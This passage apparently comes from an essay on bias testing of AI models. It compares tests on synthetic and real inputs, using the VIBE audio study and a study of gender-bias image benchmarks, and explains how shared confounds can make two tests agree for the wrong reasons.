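Researchers can avoid these questions by using only real recordings, but they then need to know how closely two tests on real recordings agree. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *VIBE*. They played recordings to 12 audio models and gave them open-ended tasks, such as suggesting hobbies for the speaker or writing a story. A language model then extracted details from the responses, such as the hobbies or the character's job, and a human annotator agreed with 97.2% of 2,280 details.

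For gender, VIBE uses 91 actors who all read the same 12 sentences. Its score, from 0 to 100, measures how much the groups' distributions of answers differ. With two groups, it is the percentage of one group's answers that would have to change to match the other's. For example, if a model assigns 30% of men to be mechanics and 10% to be nurses, and the reverse for women, with every other job equally common in both groups, the score is 20. The highest score was 46, for the hobbies suggested by the model DeSTA2.5-Audio. The researchers write that the distributions barely overlap at this level, but a score of 46 means they overlap by 54%.

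To test for significance, they randomly reassigned whole speakers, not single recordings, to groups 10,000 times and checked how often the score was at least as high as with the real groups.

Accent tests on two collections of real speech ranked 12 models similarly but not identically, with a correlation of 0.76 between the rankings (p = 0.004). The Speech Accent Archive supplied 406 speakers who each read the same paragraph, and L2-ARCTIC supplied 24 speakers who each read 400 sentences. Because two real collections agreed only this closely, a correlation of about 0.8 between rankings from generated and real speech is not a good reason to dismiss a generated test.

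Verdicts based on the published significance tests agreed much less. The two collections gave the same verdict for 29 of the 60 combinations of model and task, when about 27 would be expected by chance. The collections cover different first languages and texts, and the number of speakers affects which differences reach significance, so the disagreement doesn't mean that either is wrong. But if one of the collections had been synthetic, readers could easily have taken the same figures as proof that synthetic speech doesn't work.

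### Real photographs are distorted too

A large set of real photographs may still be a poor standard. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) examined four datasets for measuring gender bias: COCO-gender, FACET, MIAP and PHASE. They trained classifiers to predict a person's gender without seeing the person. The classifiers were correct 71% to 81% of the time when given a list of the objects in the picture, and 58% to 66% of the time when given only the background.

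They then altered these features and measured bias again. They shifted the colours, changed the brightness, blacked out 10% to 30% of the objects, or blurred the background. People could still recognise the person's gender in at least 99.5% of the altered pictures. For models that answer questions, the measure was

gap = share of "yes" answers for men − share of "yes" answers for women,

averaged over neutral questions such as whether the person is selfish. The table shows some of the largest changes, in percentage points:

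| Model and photographs | Alteration | Gap before | Gap after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl3, COCO-gender | Background slightly blurred | −0.92 | −2.53 | 175% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, COCO-gender | Background slightly blurred | −1.13 | −3.01 | 166% |
| Qwen2-VL, FACET | 10% of objects hidden | 0.65 | 0.92 | 41% |

The relative changes are large because the original gaps are tiny. A 175% change here is only 1.6 percentage points. Small gaps also make rankings easy to change. On FACET, Qwen2-VL had the smallest gap of the five models that Hirota and colleagues could compare, but two others were within 0.07 points of it. With 30% of objects hidden, its gap rose to 1.10 points, the second largest.

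Brightness has little connection with gender in three of the four collections, and changing it usually had a much smaller effect than blacking out objects or blurring backgrounds. This suggests that the larger effects don't come merely from altering the image. But blacking out objects and blurring backgrounds remove more information than changing brightness does, so the comparison isn't a perfect control.

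Hirota and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks partly measure reactions to objects and backgrounds. The benchmarks may understate gender bias in some cases, since blurring the background made the gap larger in the first two rows of the table. The researchers recommend publishing each bias score together with its sensitivity to such changes.

### What agreement can show

The model of the measured gap for biased generators also applies to real inputs. If S is the gap caused by the protected attribute, a test on generated inputs measures S + G and a test on real inputs measures S + R, where G and R are the gaps caused by any other differences between the groups in the generated and real inputs, respectively. The two tests agree whenever G equals R, even if both are nonzero.

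Suppose a model recommends people for a job as a cook and favours anyone who stands in a professional kitchen, regardless of gender. In the real photographs, more of the men are in professional kitchens, which produces a gap of 6 points. An image generator trained on similar photographs also places more of the men in professional kitchens, and the gap is 5 points. The tests agree on the verdict, the worst-served group and roughly the size of the gap. But S is zero because the model ignores gender, so both tests are wrong about the model's response to gender, even though they may correctly predict who gets recommended from such pictures.

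Agreement is therefore better evidence when the two sets of inputs are unlikely to share the same faults. The melanoma study is weak on this point, because the generator and at least two of the classifiers were trained on ISIC images. Watanabe and colleagues recommend this arrangement, since classifiers do worse on unfamiliar kinds of images. But if, for example, most of the archive's photographs of older patients came from one type of camera, the generator could reproduce the look of that camera's images and the classifiers could react to it. In *VIGNETTE*, Raj and colleagues let clothes, lighting and backgrounds vary, because they consider these part of how people of different identities appear. Real photographs contain many of the same associations.

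Disagreement between generated and real tests is just as hard to interpret. The matched grids of synthetic faces and the parliamentary portraits gave different results for skin colour, partly because the grids removed correlations that the portraits contained. A generated test can also agree with a real one on average but be wrong about individual inputs, as the false alarms with text-to-speech showed.

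A tester can look for a shared confound by altering the suspected feature in both sets. In the kitchen example, the tester could replace every background with the same plain wall. If the kitchens caused both gaps, the gaps would fall to about zero. If they stayed at 5 and 6 points, the kitchens could not be the cause, although the clothes still might be. If only the gap in the real photographs disappeared, the generated gap would need another explanation, such as a defect in how the generator draws one of the groups.
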